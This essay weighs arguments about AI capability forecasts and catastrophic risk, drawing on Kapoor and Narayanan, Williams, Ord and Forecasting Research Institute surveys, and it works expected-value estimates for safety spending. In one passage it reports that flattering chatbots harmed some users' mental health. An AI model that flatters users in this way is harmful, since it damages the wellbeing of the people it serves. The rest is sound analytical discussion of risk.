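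Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they call AI transformative. They question how fast capability turns into effects on the world, which they think depends more on how fast people and organizations change. They group people by whether they take AI's potential seriously and whether they take these human and organizational bottlenecks seriously. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, for example when they predict a century of progress within a few years. Kapoor and colleagues are surprised that some of the industry's strongest critics share the assumption that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. The "missing quadrant" consists of people who take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

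Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They treat this delay as a starting point and ask how institutions could test drugs faster.

Bottlenecks are a weaker reason to doubt AI's dangers than to doubt its benefits. The need for regulatory approval can delay the sale of a drug, but it doesn't delay an attack on a power grid. Kapoor and colleagues want many kinds of defense, of which alignment is only one, and don't suggest that bottlenecks make AI safe. They consider resilience, a society's ability to withstand and adapt to harm, the most neglected defense.

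Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, had explained the reasoning a year earlier in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They describe a long causal chain between an increase in capability and its effects on society. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers create it, so people can intervene at many points. Their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

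As evidence, they cite Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. They call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that its predictions about society overall were not even in the right direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. They add that AI has not manipulated elections in the way many people predicted, while the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users' mental health surprised most observers. These few selected examples show that someone can forecast technology well and still misjudge its effects on society, but they can't show how often that happens.

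Development and deployment are harder to separate than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. A company that uses a new model internally to write code and run experiments has already deployed it, even if the public hasn't heard of it. If that model could do serious damage, outsiders would have few chances to intervene.

Kapoor and colleagues' position also depends partly on what AI can do. They see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The team plans to repeat the test with better models. If reviewers begin to accept the papers, Kapoor and colleagues will lose one reason to doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, but clinical trials will still take years.

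The philosopher Dan Williams, in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), thinks skeptics of this kind have already conceded a great deal. The "crazy AI people", a term he uses affectionately, believe that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at virtually every cognitive task, and that these systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Williams favors what he calls responsible AI skepticism, which accepts that progress is fast and that machines could in principle do whatever a brain does, but doubts these three claims.

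According to Williams, the best arguments for that skepticism show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation more gradual than believers expect, but give no reason to doubt its direction. He also finds none of them decisive, so responsible skeptics have to allow that the believers may be right about speed and scale too, and he thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. Someone who expects the same changes in thirty years rather than three still expects an enormous change within the working lives of today's students.

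But the three claims are about how capable AI will become and how much change it will bring, not whether that change will be harmful. A risk skeptic can accept the direction and even the speed of the change and still expect things to go well. Williams's argument should therefore worry capability skeptics more than risk skeptics, except for risk skeptics whose confidence about safety depends on AI advancing slowly or remaining weak.

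### Doubts that rested on long timelines

Andrew Ng expressed a doubt of that kind when he compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation on Mars isn't worth worrying about because nobody lives there. If a million people were about to land, someone would need to plan for it, and Ng's comparison gives no reason to think the planning would be easy.

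Ord puts the risk from AI this century at 10%. A skeptic might put it at 1% only because they think superhuman AI is ten times less likely than Ord does. If they then accept Ord's probability of superhuman AI, their estimate of the risk rises to 10%. To stay at 1%, they need a new reason about aims, safeguards or power.

A skeptic may well have a reason to doubt the danger that does not depend on their view of capability. Yann LeCun's argument that AI will have no destructive drives unless people build them in never relied on long timelines, so short timelines do not weaken it. But it is fair to ask whether a skeptic gave such a reason before their doubts about capability proved wrong. If someone's estimate of capability rises tenfold and their estimate of danger does not change, they may have chosen the estimate of danger first and looked for reasons afterwards.

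People also can't tell how much support a doubt has lost unless they know how strong it was. Someone who meant that AGI had a 10% chance has much less to correct than someone who meant one in a million. One commenter on *Failures in technology forecasting?* argued that things would look very different if everyone knew that Ng's remark about Mars meant a 10% chance of AGI, but doubted that experts who talked this way would have named a figure nearly that high.

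Experts think capability and danger are connected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They gave separate estimates for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median estimates.

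| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five over the longer periods and by about twelve for 2030. In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protections before a catastrophe on this scale.

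Suppose someone accepts the figures for 2100 and treats slow and rapid progress as the only two possibilities. If they give rapid progress a 10% chance, their overall estimate of catastrophe is 2.8%. If they give it a 50% chance, the estimate is 6%. So underestimating the chance of rapid progress fivefold roughly halves the estimate of danger, and even someone certain of rapid progress would give catastrophe this century only a 10% chance.

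Forecasts by AI models give a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the combined forecast of four leading models put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by the end of 2030 at 0.47%. The combined estimate rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.7%, when each model assumed that the best AI system six months later would score at the high end of that model's forecast range on a capability index. The models learned from what people have written about AI risk, so their agreement with human experts is weak additional evidence.

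### Did the more accurate forecasters worry more?

If errors about capability discredit doubts about danger, people who forecast well should tend to be more worried than people who forecast badly. The Forecasting Research Institute checked this using its 2022 tournament, which had asked 169 people for both short-range forecasts and the chance of various catastrophes by 2100. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored the participants on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

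The Forecasting Research Institute ranked participants by accuracy, divided them into four groups, and compared each group's median estimates of long-term risk. It also calculated the correlation between accuracy and each estimate. All the correlations were close to zero, meaning that estimates of risk showed little tendency to rise or fall with accuracy, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-range accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose assessments of long-term risk are most credible.

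This counts equally against those who say that the people who were right about AI are the worried ones and against skeptics who would like to say that good forecasters have looked into AI risk and found little to fear.

But the test was not very sensitive. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a weak relationship. Luck in the scores makes a relationship even harder to detect. If the true correlation between forecasting skill and worry is 0.3, but only 30% of the variation in scores reflects skill, the researchers should expect to see a correlation of 0.3 times the square root of 0.3, or about 0.16, which is barely distinguishable from chance. The actual share of luck is unknown, but the best and worst groups of experts and superforecasters scored only 0.18 standard deviations apart.

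The scores also covered much more than AI, since the 38 questions included some on bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The experts' optimism improved their scores on AI but lowered them on climate technology. A participant who was right about every AI benchmark could therefore end up with an average score. Comparing accuracy on the AI questions alone with estimates of AI risk would test the argument more directly, but there were so few of these questions that luck would matter even more.

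Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit the subject poorly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find short-term events that stand in for long-run outcomes. When the next questions are settled in 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead have different views about existential risk. A correlation would show what good forecasters believe, but not whether their estimates for 2100 are right.

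The institute's 2026 survey is another sign that people can expect slow AI progress and still expect serious harm. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did. In 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62%, and the median member of the public 35%. Such an event would be far smaller than a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and the superforecasters in the survey may not be the ones who took part in the tournament.

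### The reply from stakes

Ord can accept all of this because he asks only that people not "bet our lives" on an expert's dismissal. Such a bet can be a bad one even if it will probably succeed.

Suppose a research program would cost $50 billion and reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by a twentieth, and that the catastrophe would kill a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people. If progress is slow, the experts put the risk at 2% by 2100, a figure even a capability skeptic could accept. The program would lower that risk to 1.9%, saving 800,000 lives on average at $62,500 each. If a risk skeptic thinks the chance is only 0.2%, the program would save 80,000 lives on average at $625,000 each. American regulators commonly accept costs of around $10 million for each death they prevent, so the program is good value on either estimate.

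If a life is valued at $10 million, the program is worthwhile unless the chance of catastrophe is below 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. For someone who starts at 2%, an expert's dismissal would bring the estimate that low only if it had a likelihood ratio of about 160. To reach that ratio, even experts who dismissed the danger of every harmless technology could dismiss no more than one in 160 of the technologies that go on to cause a catastrophe. Nobody has shown that experts are nearly that reliable, which is Ord's point about their track record.

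The same point applies to risk skeptics who, unlike Rutherford, were never wrong about capability. Their doubts are too weak to bet on unless the skeptics are nearly certain.

The obvious objection is that such reasoning can justify any precaution. Someone might warn that radio broadcasts will attract hostile aliens who kill everyone. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is about 8,000 lives, which seems to be a reason to spend billions silencing the world's transmitters. Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens a disaster so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to oblige you to hand over your wallet.

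The best answer is that the probability needs support from something other than the size of the disaster. The one-in-a-million chance of hostile aliens is invented, and one could just as easily invent a chance that silence would offend them. The figures for AI are uncertain, and the people who gave them have no record of accuracy on such questions. But they are large groups of informed people whose reasons can be discussed, and their figures are in whole percentage points. Someone who thinks the true figure is below one in 8,000 can argue for that, but not just by pointing out that the stakes are large.

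This answer works best when the calculation counts only people alive now. Ord cares about all the generations that extinction would prevent, and including them can bring the problem back. If the loss is 8 trillion lives rather than 800 million, the research program is worth its cost even at odds of about one in 80 million. Experts could not reliably establish that a risk is smaller than that, so almost any doubt would justify the spending.

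Precautions can also do harm, including causing deaths. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Suppose that a ten-year halt to AI development would cost $10 trillion in lost income and delayed medicine, and would cut the risk of catastrophe in half. At a 2% risk, the halt costs $1.25 million for each life it saves, which regulators would readily accept. At 0.2%, it costs $12.5 million, which is more than they usually pay. The skeptic and the believer could both support the research program without settling their disagreement, but to decide on the halt they would need to know whose estimate is better.
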